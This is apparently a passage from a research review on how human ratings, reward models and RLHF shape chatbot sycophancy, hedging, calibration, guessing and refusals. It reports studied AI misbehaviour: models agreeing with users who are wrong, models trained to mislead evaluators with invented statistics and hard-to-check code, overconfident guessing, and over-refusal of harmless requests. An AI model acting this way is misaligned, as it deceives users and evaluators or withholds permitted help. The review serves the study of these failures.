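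They applied the grader to HH-RLHF, votes from Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment, a newer dataset in which people in five countries chose the best of four answers. For each dataset they calculated a margin, which is how often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one minus how often it was the less agreeable one. They also calculated a margin for inappropriate agreement, where an answer fails to challenge a claim that needs correction.

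The first and third columns of figures below show their margins in percentage points. The other two columns are calculated from their results and leave out ties.

| Dataset | Margin for the more agreeable answer | Its share of wins, without ties | Margin for inappropriate agreement | Its share of wins, without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | 59% | +2.3 | 58% |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | 59% | +2.0 | 55% |
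| Community Alignment | +1.5 | 52% | +0.1 | 50% |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues call the preference for agreement weak, and the margins for inappropriate agreement are small. One reason is that in most pairs the two answers were graded the same on this property, so those pairs can't show how much raters value it. In 80 percent of Arena pairs, for example, the grader found inappropriate agreement in both answers or in neither. In the rest, voters chose the inappropriately agreeing answer 55 percent of the time.

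An answer that wrongly supports a user's mistake should lose most comparisons with an otherwise equal answer that does not. If it wins 50 percent of them, raters are giving honesty no weight. The study is therefore evidence against the claim that raters generally reward flattery, but not against the milder claim that they undervalue correction.

The compared answers also differed in other ways, and the inappropriately agreeing ones may have been better in some of them. The grader's mistakes would also push the shares towards 50 percent. The grader matched the researchers' judgments on about 92 percent of 299 test examples, but on the real preference data it agreed with two other AI graders only 71 and 78 percent of the time about whether an answer was inappropriately agreeable. With all three graders, the margin for agreement was positive in every dataset and smallest in Community Alignment.

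In all three datasets, raters also tended to reject answers that strongly challenged a valid claim, by margins of 0.7 to 4.1 points. Simply training a model to disagree more would therefore make it worse in a way that people notice.

The margins depended heavily on the type of claim:

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
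| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The first row is what a developer would hope for, because the user was right. The last row is more worrying for Chatbot Arena. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' example of a moral error is a user whose landlord ignored black mould and who now plans to post fake reviews from several accounts. A good answer accepts the anger as reasonable but not the plan. When users made claims of this general kind, Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one.

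The paper reports only that each of these figures is based on more than 100 pairs, so the small negative margin could be chance. Chance is less likely to explain the large difference between the two datasets. An AI grader also labeled which moral claims were invalid, and voters may have disagreed with its labels.

A reward model trained mostly on valid claims could still learn the wrong lesson. If agreement usually wins because users are usually right, the reward model may start to favour agreement in general. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility but did not train a model on the votes to test it. (They did train one with AI judges that followed written rubrics, which is a separate matter.)

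### Who rates and what they are told

The raters' role differs across the three datasets. Arena voters usually judge replies to their own questions and receive little instruction. HH-RLHF crowdworkers chose the more helpful answer while imagining they had written the request. Community Alignment was designed to capture differences in values between countries, which may have led its raters to think about more than their own satisfaction.

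An Arena voter who has just described a quarrel with a friend has a stronger personal reason to like an answer that takes their side than a crowdworker reading about the same quarrel. This would explain why invalid moral claims produced a much larger margin in Arena than in HH-RLHF, and it fits Shapira and colleagues' conjecture that sycophancy is worse when people rate replies to their own prompts.

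The results for high-stakes claims show the same pattern. The margin for agreement was larger for high-stakes claims than for low-stakes ones in Arena (16.3 versus 7.8 points) but smaller in HH-RLHF (2.9 versus 12.5 points). HH-RLHF's crowdworkers may become more careful when a mistake could hurt someone, while Arena's users may want reassurance when they have a lot at stake. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not test these motives.

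The prompts differed too. Arena had the largest share of users who seemed closed to disagreement, and preference for agreement was stronger in their conversations. When Arena users made an invalid claim but invited criticism, voters slightly preferred the less agreeable answer, by 3.5 points. So the same platform can reward agreement or correction, depending on what the user seems to want.

The datasets also differ in subject matter. About 92 percent of the HH-RLHF examples included a factual claim, compared with 59 percent of those in Community Alignment. In Community Alignment, 37 percent of examples included a claim about the user's character or abilities. Arena also usually compares two different models, whose answers can differ in many ways besides agreement.

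Language does not seem to explain the low margin in Community Alignment, because the margin was only 0.7 points among the English examples. But raters in the United States favored the more agreeable answer by 10.1 points when the user had made a false factual claim. That figure rests on only about 125 choices, because each choice among four answers supplied three of the 375 pairs.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that developers recruit more representative raters and balance the kinds of claims in their data. Both ideas are reasonable, but the comparison cannot show which would help more, because the raters, instructions, prompts and answers all changed at once. Someone would need to keep the pairs the same and change only the instructions or only the group of raters.

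The instructions given to raters may, on their own, substantially change what a preference dataset rewards. OpenAI gave its InstructGPT raters different priorities for training and for the final evaluations, so truthfulness would presumably have a different weight in a regression on each set of choices.

### Votes against refusals

Refusals hardly appear in these studies of agreement and hedging, but they are easy to find in Arena data. *What's In My Human Feedback?* reports that Arena users tend to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic content. It also found that Reddit users preferred jokes and informality, while raters in HH-RLHF and the PRISM dataset did not. The effect of even a simple feature on ratings therefore depends on where the data came from.

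Some of the losing refusals were probably over-refusals, which should lose. But many of the winning answers contained toxic content, which suggests that other refusals were correct, at least by the social standard. The voters had usually made the requests themselves, so they had the conflict of interest described earlier.

### Whether raters have a preference to measure

All of these weights depend on the assumption that a rater's choice reflects a real preference. Ghafouri and colleagues propose testing this by asking the same rater about the same item on another day, rewording it without changing its meaning, or swapping the order of the answers. They also propose comparing the rater's judgements on different items that involve the same value. If the judgements change when nothing relevant has changed, they probably do not express a settled view.

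Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent ratings in PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot answers. One person gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to the same exchange, in which the user wrote "Hello" and the chatbot offered to help. The researchers examined 44 cases in which a rater's scores for an identical answer differed by at least 15 points. They attributed 57 percent of these to raters having no real opinion and 32 percent to raters forming an opinion on the spot. In one case of on-the-spot opinion, a rater scored a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and then 54. The rater may have seen the reply as balanced the first time and evasive the second.

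These percentages describe only cases that were already inconsistent, and the researchers sorted those cases by judgement. Many were greetings and thanks, where an unstable score does little harm.

In the PluriHarms dataset, 100 people scored the harmfulness of requests, including three pairs that meant the same thing but were worded differently. Raters' scores for the two versions differed by 15 points or less in 70.8 percent of cases, but by more than 30 points in 16.7 percent. Most judgements were therefore fairly stable, but a sizeable minority depended on phrasing.

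The figure of 18.6 percent for flipped harm verdicts needs more caution because it seems to add two results together. Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five raters at random and took the majority verdict on each of the 150 requests in PluriHarms, counting scores above 50 as harmful. Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing only from the more consistent half flipped 17 verdicts, and drawing only from the less consistent half flipped 11. If the published figure is the sum, removing the less consistent half alone flipped about 11 percent of verdicts.

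Their measure of inconsistency may also penalise good judgement. It divides the variation in a rater's scores within one theme, such as privacy, by the variation in random groups of that rater's scores. This largely corrects for raters who use only part of the scale. But a theme can contain both mild and serious requests, and a rater who scores them very differently will look inconsistent. Such a rater may also give lower scores on average because they recognise the mild requests. The link between inconsistency and leniency therefore does not show that the lenient raters were careless.

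Sensitivity to wording does more damage than random inconsistency, because it can lead raters to reward a technical phrase or a reassuring tone that they would not defend on reflection. Consistency checks also miss raters who reliably apply an unintended standard. Someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "supportive" would pass every repeated test, but a regression on their choices would show a strong preference for agreement.

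The most widely used preference datasets rarely ask the same person about the same answers twice, so researchers cannot tell how much of the weight raters put on agreement or plain wording comes from settled preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that adding this check by repeating 5 percent of the items in a $5,000 project would cost only another $250. Researchers have not yet tested whether removing or discounting inconsistent raters produces a better reward model.

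## Tests of reward models and training runs

Raters in the public datasets showed only slight preferences against hedging and for agreement. Fitting a reward model to such choices, and then training a language model against its scores, can strengthen or weaken these preferences.

### How reward models score a hedge

Zhou and colleagues tested an older reward model on fragments such as "I think it's", with no answer attached. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five public reward models on complete answers. One of the five led RewardBench 2, a standard test of how well reward models pick the better answer.

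They took multiple-choice questions from four collections covering arithmetic, general knowledge and reasoning, and wrote each answer in two ways. The direct version began "The answer is", and the hedged version began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". A reward model that can answer the question should score the four kinds of answer in this order:

correct and direct ≥ correct but hedged ≥ wrong but hedged ≥ wrong and direct

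A hedge should slightly lower the score of a correct answer, because it makes the user doubt something true, but raise the score of a wrong one, because it prompts the user to check.

The hedge usually lowered the score of wrong answers too. On MMLU, a large set of exam questions, the hedged wrong answer outscored the direct wrong answer between 2 and 38 percent of the time, depending on the reward model. Across all 20 combinations of reward model and question set, the figure exceeded 50 percent only once, at 63 percent.

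These percentages overstate the problem in one way. The two wrong answers differ only in the hedge, so a reward model with even a tiny penalty for hedging would rank the direct one higher every time. Comparing a hedged correct answer with a direct wrong one better shows the size of the penalty, because the wrong answer scores higher only if the penalty outweighs the reward for being correct. Hedging the correct answer lowered its win rate against the wrong one by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The reward model that led RewardBench 2 scored the hedged correct answer above the direct wrong one on only 46 percent of MMLU questions and 27 percent of arithmetic questions.

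Fein and colleagues also checked whether the penalty depended on whether the reward model could answer the question correctly. On MMLU questions that the leading model got right, it scored the direct version of the correct answer above the hedged version 99.7 percent of the time. The figure was still 98.6 percent on questions it got wrong, so the model penalised the phrase almost regardless of whether the doubt was justified.

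"I'm not entirely sure" is also close to the wording that made people think less of human advisers in Gaertig and Simmons's studies. A hedge such as "about 70 percent likely" might lower the score less. Fein and colleagues tested finished reward models, so their results don't show whether the penalty came from human votes, AI judgements or the language models underlying the reward models.

### Removing the penalty

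A reward model represents each answer as a long list of numbers and calculates the score from that list. Fein and colleagues averaged the lists for hedged answers, did the same for direct answers, and subtracted one average from the other. The result is a direction, p, that roughly stands for hedging. They then removed from every new list, h, the part that lies along this direction:

h′ = h − α(p · h)p

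Here p has length 1, p · h measures how far the list h extends along p, and α sets how much of that to remove. As an invented example with two-number lists, let p be (0.6, 0.8) and h be (2, 1). Then p · h is 2, and with α at 1 the new list is (0.8, −0.6). This list has no component along p, so the score can no longer depend on that component. The method needs no retraining, and about 500 example questions were enough for most of the question sets.

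Hedging a correct answer had lowered its score by 22.6 points on average, and the intervention removed almost all of this penalty. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1 percent, so the reward models did not get worse at scoring responses in general.

The correction also weakened a preference that Fein and colleagues wanted to keep. On arithmetic questions that the leading model got right, it had always scored the direct correct answer above the hedged one, but after the correction it did so only 60 percent of the time. However, the corrected scores depended more on the model's existing knowledge, which the fixed penalty had obscured. On MMLU, the leading model now favoured the direct version of the correct answer 65 percent of the time when it got the question right and 34 percent when it got it wrong.

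In a related test adapted from Leng and colleagues, Fein and colleagues added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to each answer. They measured how closely the label a reward model scored highest tracked whether the model had picked the right answer, from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (a perfect one). Full correction raised this figure from 0.18 to 0.39 for one reward model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for another, which did best with a half-strength correction. A developer would therefore have to tune the method for each reward model.

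The same approach failed for sycophancy. Fein and colleagues kept only questions that a reward model answered correctly when the user gave no opinion, then had the user suggest a wrong answer. The five reward models favored the wrong answer on 24 to 63 percent of these questions. Removing an "agreement" direction reduced this only by also reducing agreement with users who were right, or by causing other problems. This fits Bhattacharjee and colleagues' suggestion that reward models learn about agreement mostly from users who are right.

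The penalty for hedging looks like a fairly simple bias, while the reward for agreement is mixed up with useful judgement. Fein and colleagues did not train a language model using the scores corrected for hedging, so it is still unclear whether the correction would produce a better calibrated chatbot.

### How training enlarges a small preference

Shapira and colleagues worked out what happens when a language model trains against scores like these. Training rewards high scores and penalises drift from the starting model. If it runs perfectly, the result has a simple form:

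new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(β × score)

The symbol ∝ means "in proportion to", and β measures how hard training pushes towards high scores. When β is 0, nothing changes.

Suppose a user states a false belief, and the starting model agrees in 20 percent of its answers and corrects the user in the rest. Suppose also that a reward model scores every agreeing answer 0.3 higher than every correction, which is an invented figure. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward model would learn this gap if 57 percent of raters preferred the agreeing answer.

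The odds of agreement start at 20 to 80, or 0.25, and the formula multiplies them by exp(0.3β). The last column shows the result if corrections score 0.3 higher instead.

| Strength of training (β) | Agreement if agreeing answers score higher | Agreement if corrections score higher |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 25% | 16% |
| 5 | 53% | 5% |
| 10 | 83% | 1% |

Raters never preferred agreement by more than 57 to 43, yet strong training makes the model agree 83 percent of the time. The same training almost eliminates agreement if raters lean against it by the same small margin. The direction in which the scores lean therefore matters most, since stronger training can make up for a small gap.

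Shapira and colleagues prove a general version for any behaviour, such as flattery or a confident tone. Training makes the behaviour more common exactly when it tends to occur in the starting model's answers that have a larger exp(β × score).

The effect also depends on the starting model, because training has little sycophancy to amplify in a model that already corrects users reliably. If the starting model agreed with the false belief only 1 percent of the time, training at β = 5 would raise that to about 4 percent, not 53.

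Real scores also vary within each kind of answer, and strong training depends more on the highest scores than on the averages. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while nine in ten corrections score 0 and the tenth scores 5. Very weak training makes agreement more common because agreeing answers have the higher average, but strong training makes agreement rarer because it favours the few corrections that score 5. Strong training can therefore favour honesty even when the average correction scores badly, if the reward model gives excellent corrections very high scores.

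### Testing the prediction

When Shapira and colleagues measured real reward models, responses that agreed with the user had a higher average score than those that didn't on only about 30 to 40 percent of prompts, so training should reduce sycophancy on most prompts. Agreement scored higher slightly more often when the user challenged a correct answer with "Are you sure?" than when the user suggested a wrong one.

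The three reward models had between about 0.4 and 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The share was nearly the same for all three. Some of the prompts were also poor tests of honesty. One asked for the model's favourite colour and suggested blue, which is not a misconception.

The theory was tested with best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes N answers and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. This imitates training without changing the language model, and a larger N selects more strongly for high scores. If 20 percent of answers agree with the user and agreeing answers always score higher, the chosen answer agrees whenever at least one of the N does. That happens 59 percent of the time with four answers and 97 percent with 16.

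The researchers split the prompts by whether agreement or correction scored higher on average. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement scored higher and fell on the others, as predicted.

This is partly built into the method, because picking the answers a reward model scores highest will usually produce more of what it scores highly. But the researchers had measured the scores on replies that another language model wrote under instructions to agree or correct, and the test showed that the predictions also held for ordinary answers written without those instructions.

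They also compared a model before and after reinforcement learning. It was more sycophantic afterwards, so the increases on some prompts must have outweighed any decreases on the rest. But the model may have been trained against different scores from the ones they measured, so this comparison supports the theory less strongly than the best-of-N test does.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the score of any answer that agrees with a user who is wrong. They derive the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement:

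penalty = (1/β) × ln(average of exp(β × score) for agreeing answers ÷ the same average for corrections)

If the result is negative, no penalty is needed. In the invented example, every agreeing answer scores 0.3 higher, so the penalty is 0.3 and agreement stays at 20 percent. The paper proves that, of all the ways to prevent an increase in agreement, this penalty changes the result of ordinary training the least.

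The proposal is only theoretical so far, although Shapira and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection. It also doesn't remove sycophancy already present in the starting model. The hardest practical problem is that the penalty applies only when the user is wrong, so using it requires a way to check the user's claims. This is easy if the claim is about the capital of Australia, but may be impossible if it is the user's account of a quarrel.

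### Training that won approval without accuracy

If raters cannot see a failure, training may teach a model to make its failures more convincing. The best-known demonstration is *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), which used small models that are now well out of date.

Their first task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Evaluators then had three minutes to decide which answer was correct, with access to the passage. The second task used APPS, a set of programming problems, and evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked. Evaluators earned more for correct judgements, so they had a reason to look for errors.

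For QuALITY, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena and one on earlier human judgements of similar arguments. For APPS, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model. Instead, they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests, because their evaluators usually ran only two or three simple tests.

| Task and reward | Change in approval, in percentage points | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers that evaluators approved, before and after |
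|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, Arena votes | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| QuALITY, earlier judgements | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| APPS, two easy tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. Approval can still rise because evaluators approve some wrong answers, and training can increase the share they approve. In the Arena version, about half of the model's answers were wrong, so approving another 23.5 percent of those adds nearly 12 points to overall approval, which is more than the whole increase.

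The trained model made up more believable evidence, such as statistics that were not in the passage, and its arguments contradicted themselves less often. Its programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied on simple tests, which the programs passed. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled evaluators far less often. The problem was therefore the choice of reward, not reinforcement learning itself.

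### A failed replication

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2025) reports serious problems in the original paper's code. For the QuALITY task, the code gave the language model only the first 482 tokens of each story. GPT-4o judged that 86 to 88 percent of the shortened stories lacked enough information to answer the question. The reward model received the question, the two answers and the argument, but none of the story. Because the language model could rarely find the right answer and the reward model could not recognise it, there was almost nothing to reward except a persuasive argument. When Chandna, Fluri and Carroll ran the original code, the trained model chose the same letter about 98 percent of the time.

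They then repeated the Arena version with the full story available to both models. They also used a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training, whereas it had stayed near 50 percent in the original.

The restored stories do not explain the whole difference. When Chandna and colleagues kept the newer setup but cut the stories again, the model's accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose, although the model learned little. They repeated only one of the three versions, without human evaluators, so they did not measure whether the more accurate model was still better at defending its remaining errors. The APPS code had a milder form of the same fault, cutting off about a third of the problem descriptions.

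The reason Wen gave them was that human judges in an earlier study had not seen the full story either. Raters in real projects also often cannot check an answer, but the published paper presented the setup as ordinary practice and did not mention the missing stories.

The study is therefore best read as an extreme case of raters not seeing a failure. It supports the claim that approval and correctness can diverge when nothing in the reward depends on the truth, but it is poor evidence of how much they diverge in ordinary RLHF, where the reward model can usually distinguish some right answers from wrong ones. The replication suggests that even Arena votes can improve accuracy when the relevant facts are available.

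### Calibration before and after training

Calibration seems to offer a simpler test, because researchers can measure it before and after a model learns from feedback. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 gives both measurements, in charts that Kalai and colleagues reprint. Before reinforcement learning, the probabilities that the model gave to A, B, C and D on multiple-choice questions matched how often each was right, but they matched much less well afterwards.

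The charts use internal probabilities, which users do not see. A model could assign an answer a 95 percent probability and still write "I'm not sure", so the charts do not directly measure how confident GPT-4 sounded.

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, made the same comparison for six open models from Meta, Alibaba and Google. They used expected calibration error, which sorts predictions into groups by confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

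calibration error = Σ (group's share of predictions) × |accuracy − average confidence|

A model that gave every prediction 80 percent confidence and was right 60 percent of the time would have an error of 0.20. These are the results on MMLU. The last column is for the finished model answering in its usual chat format.

| Model | Calibration error of the base model | Calibration error of the finished chat model |
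|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 0.10 | 0.25 |

All six models became more accurate but worse calibrated, and the larger model in each family ended up better calibrated than the smaller one. Most of the loss in calibration came from the later training, and the chat format added only about 0.03 on average.

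The models' stated confidence, which is closer to what a user sees, also became less accurate. The researchers asked each model for a percentage confidence in every possible answer. The average error rose from 0.39 for the base models to 0.61 for the chat models. The chat models also gave an answer more confidence when it appeared as their own earlier reply than when the user had proposed it. For stated percentages, the average difference was 18 points.

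Later training includes imitation of written examples and several kinds of reinforcement learning as well as preference ratings. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues did not separate the effects of these, so their study cannot establish whether raters' dislike of hedging is the cause.

### Why perfect ratings could still harm calibration

Reinforcement learning can make a model's internal probabilities less accurate even if all the feedback is correct. Suppose a model is given many similar questions, where the right answer is A for 70 percent of them and B for the rest, and it cannot distinguish the two kinds.

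Early training penalises the model by minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the text that actually followed. If A follows 70 percent of the time and B follows the other 30 percent, a model that puts 70 percent on A has an average penalty of 0.61, while one that puts 95 percent on A has an average penalty of 0.93. The average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the actual frequencies. Statisticians call a penalty with this property a proper loss.

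Now suppose that reinforcement learning gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A earns 0.7 on average and B earns 0.3. Training at β = 5 raises the probability of A from 70 to about 95 percent, by the formula Shapira and colleagues use. A is still right only 70 percent of the time, so the model becomes badly overconfident even though the reward scored every answer correctly.

Training on almost any score that does not account for how sure the model is would cause some loss of calibration, so a measured loss is not by itself evidence that raters undervalue calibration.

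*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found a pattern consistent with this in three versions of the same small model, Mistral-7B. One was the base model, one was trained only to imitate examples, and one was also trained on preference pairs, without using a proper loss. Only the last was significantly miscalibrated. Its preference pairs came mostly from an AI judge, so human dislike of hedging cannot be the direct cause.

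*Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) found that training models to imitate examples also damaged calibration, and suggests that this happens when the test questions differ from the training examples. That would explain why *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) found that imitation restored calibration that earlier reinforcement learning had damaged. The researchers trained a small Qwen model on the same kinds of tasks that they later tested it on.

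The same experiment included further reinforcement learning on identical data. This training made the model more accurate but hardly better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. The model's confidence scored 0.809 at separating the two, up from 0.806, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### Graders that give no credit for "I don't know"

Automated tests can discourage models from admitting ignorance even when no human rates the answers. Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that this is a major reason why models keep inventing facts. Most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. If a model has a 10 percent chance of guessing a birthday correctly, a guess earns 0.1 points on average and "I don't know" earns none, so guessing is always the better strategy. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The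 tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its instructions could still lead the grader to prefer a fair answer with invented details to an admission of ignorance.

The guessing starts in pretraining. Kalai and colleagues prove that a well-calibrated base model will make up some facts even if its training text contains no errors. If 20 percent of the birthdays in that text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. Later training has to teach the model not to guess, and tests of this kind don't reward that. Kalai and colleagues also note that RLHF has reduced some kinds of error, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, so human feedback does not always make models less truthful.

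Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, compare two OpenAI models. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, so anyone who looked only at accuracy would have chosen o4-mini. But o4-mini was less reliable. It answered almost every question and was wrong more than three quarters of the time, while GPT-5-mini often declined to answer and made far fewer errors.

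They then tried a simple safeguard on four leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered every question twice and declined if its two answers disagreed. This reduced errors in all four models, but it also reduced accuracy, because some of the discarded answers were right. A developer competing on accuracy would therefore have reason to leave the safeguard out.

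Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how the test scores errors. A correct answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0, and an error loses t / (1 − t) points, where t is the confidence above which the model should answer. At t = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points. Answering with 80 percent confidence then has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, but at 60 percent the expected score is −0.6, so the model should decline. When the researchers stated the scoring this way, GPT-5-mini scored higher than o4-mini.

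Human raters and automated graders can both push a model towards guessing. A rater who learned the real birthday might stop choosing the invented one, but the grader already has the real date and still scores "I don't know" no higher than a wrong answer. Neither better informed raters nor better scoring rules would therefore fix both problems alone.

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) blames both RLHF and tests that give no credit for admitting ignorance. How much each contributes is unknown. Kalai and colleagues show which behaviour the tests reward, but not how much of a finished model's guessing comes from developers' efforts to score well on them. To find out, researchers could train separate copies of one base model on human ratings alone, on right-or-wrong grading alone, and on grading that penalises errors, then compare how often each copy guesses when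 it should decline.

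## Observation of deployed systems

Users of a released chatbot decide for themselves what to ask, which answer to vote for and whether to write again, whereas people who rate answers for a study or a training set usually do a task that somebody else designed. Public logs record some of these users' decisions. The logs are most informative about refusals, because researchers can identify a refusal by reading the reply, but would also have to know the truth to identify a false claim or unjustified confidence.

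### Votes on refusals

Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed 49,938 votes from Chatbot Arena, each on two models' replies to a single prompt. Pasch labelled 3,500 replies by hand. A reply was an "ethical refusal" if it declined a request as illegal, harmful or inappropriate, and a "technical refusal" if it declined because the model lacked the information or the ability, for example when a user asked for the current gold price. A reply that raised one of these concerns but still attempted an answer was a "disclaimer". A text classifier trained on these labels then sorted the remaining replies. Its labels matched Pasch's on 88 percent of the replies held back for testing.

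The last column is calculated from Pasch's figures and leaves out ties.

| Type of reply | Won | Lost | Tied | Share of wins, without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 36% | 33% | 31% | 52% |
| Ethical disclaimer | 38% | 34% | 28% | 53% |
| Technical disclaimer | 30% | 39% | 31% | 43% |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 46% | 39% | 26% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 51% | 41% | 14% |

Against ordinary answers, ethical refusals won only 4 percent of votes and technical refusals 13 percent. The real penalty for refusing is probably larger, because any ordinary answers the classifier mislabelled as refusals would have raised these win rates.

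Users had good reason to vote against many of these refusals. OpenAI's moderation tool, which scores text for harmful content, did not flag 70 percent of the prompts that received an ethical refusal. Some were requests for light-hearted jokes or ways to cheat in a video game. Pasch found that refusals won 11 percent of votes and lost 43 percent on flagged prompts, compared with 7 and 55 percent on unflagged ones. Excluding ties, refusals won 20 percent of votes on flagged prompts and 11 percent on unflagged ones.

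Voters, who had written the prompts themselves, were somewhat more forgiving of refusals when the request was more clearly harmful, though part of the difference may come from the other model's reply. Both models are more likely to refuse a harmful prompt, and a refusal can tie with or beat another refusal. Ethical disclaimers won 38 percent of votes overall but only 27 percent against ordinary answers, which shows how much the other reply matters. Pasch's comparison of flagged and unflagged prompts does not hold that reply constant. The paper's breakdown of flagged prompts by type may also contain copying errors, because the results for sexual and violent prompts are identical, as are those for two kinds of illicit prompt.

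Technical refusals are the closest thing in these votes to an honest "I don't know", and voters penalized them less. But Pasch did not check whether the competing answers were true. A voter who preferred a model that gave a gold price may have rewarded a real price or an invented one, and only a preference for an invented price would show that ratings undervalue admitting ignorance.

Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, used votes from the same site to model how refusal policies affect developers' market shares. But users give up nothing by voting, and someone who votes against a refusal may keep using the model.

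### Whether users write again after a refusal

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, measured what users did after a chatbot responded. Chatbots normally generate text with some randomness, so the same model may refuse a prompt once and answer it another time. This creates a natural experiment in which chance determines which users are refused. In the logs of one version of GPT-4, ten conversations began with the same request, for an episode of a series based on the film *Encanto* in which one character hypnotises her cousin into acting like a dog. The model refused nine times and complied once. Because the requests were identical, they cannot explain any difference in what the users did afterwards.

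Few prompts repeat word for word, so Kireyev also used statistical models to predict how likely each user would have been to write again if the chatbot had answered. The predictions came from the text of the prompt and its risk score. The core of the calculation is:

effect of refusing ≈ average, over refused conversations, of (Y − m)

Y is 1 if the user wrote again after the refusal and 0 if not, and m is the predicted chance that the user would have written again after an answer. In one of the nine refused *Encanto* conversations, m was 0.29 and the user wrote nothing more, so that conversation contributed 0 − 0.29 = −0.29. Kireyev then used the answered conversations to correct for errors in the predictions.

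The adjustment changes the results a lot for some models. Users of Koala-13B, an early open model, were 21 percentage points less likely to write again after a refusal than after an answer, but the adjusted difference was only about 3 points. People who send risky prompts tend to stop sooner whatever the reply, so the unadjusted difference overstates the effect of refusing.

The study covered 15 models in two public collections of logs, one from a research demonstration site and the other from a free chatbot that ran OpenAI's models. Some models appear in two samples of users, and 13 combinations of model and sample had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven of these, a refusal made users 2.9 to 17.4 percentage points less likely to send another message. For one version of GPT-4 Turbo, the drop was 13.4 points, which is large given that only about 36 to 41 percent of its users wrote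 again after an answer.

In the other six, Kireyev could not distinguish the effect from zero. That covers very different results:

| Model and sample | Estimated change, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini, extra risky prompts | −0.2 | −0.7 to +0.3 |
| Llama 13B base model | +0.3 | −1.2 to +1.8 |
| GPT-4o mini, general use | −1.0 | −2.4 to +0.4 |
| Koala-13B | −3.1 | −6.4 to +0.2 |
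| GPT-4o mini, extra risky prompts | −4.9 | −11.5 to +1.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, extra risky prompts | +8.2 | −5.9 to +22.2 |

The GPT-4.1 mini result is good evidence that refusals caused almost no loss in that setting, because the interval is narrow. The second GPT-4o mini result is compatible with both no effect and a loss of 11 points.

Another message is a poor sign that a user is satisfied. GPT-3.5 Turbo users kept writing after a refusal because they had not yet got what they wanted. After a refusal, 78 percent of their non-empty messages repeated the refused request or pushed it further. Of all their follow-up messages, 41 percent were empty, which made the model try again and often produced the content it had just refused.

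Leaving is just as ambiguous. If a person asks for help tracking a former partner's phone, gets a refusal and gives up, the refusal has worked, yet the departure counts against it. Someone who asks for Adam Kalai's birthday and gets an invented date may also leave at once, satisfied. Kireyev did not separate correct refusals from over-refusals. The sample included any prompt with a moderation score above 0.01, a threshold low enough to include the *Encanto* request, so many of the refusals were probably unnecessary.

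The penalty for refusing also depended on who was using the model. Each refusal by GPT-4o lost it 7.6 points in the general sample but 2.9 points in the sample with extra risky prompts, where users may have been more used to refusals. Across three versions of GPT-4 released between March 2023 and January 2024, the penalty fell from 17.4 to 9.8 points. Newer versions may have worded their refusals better or been better at choosing when to refuse, but the users also changed over that period.

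All of these models are now old, and both sites attracted enthusiasts and people testing the systems. The only outcome measured is the next message in one conversation, so the study does not show whether anybody stopped using a chatbot because it refused.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

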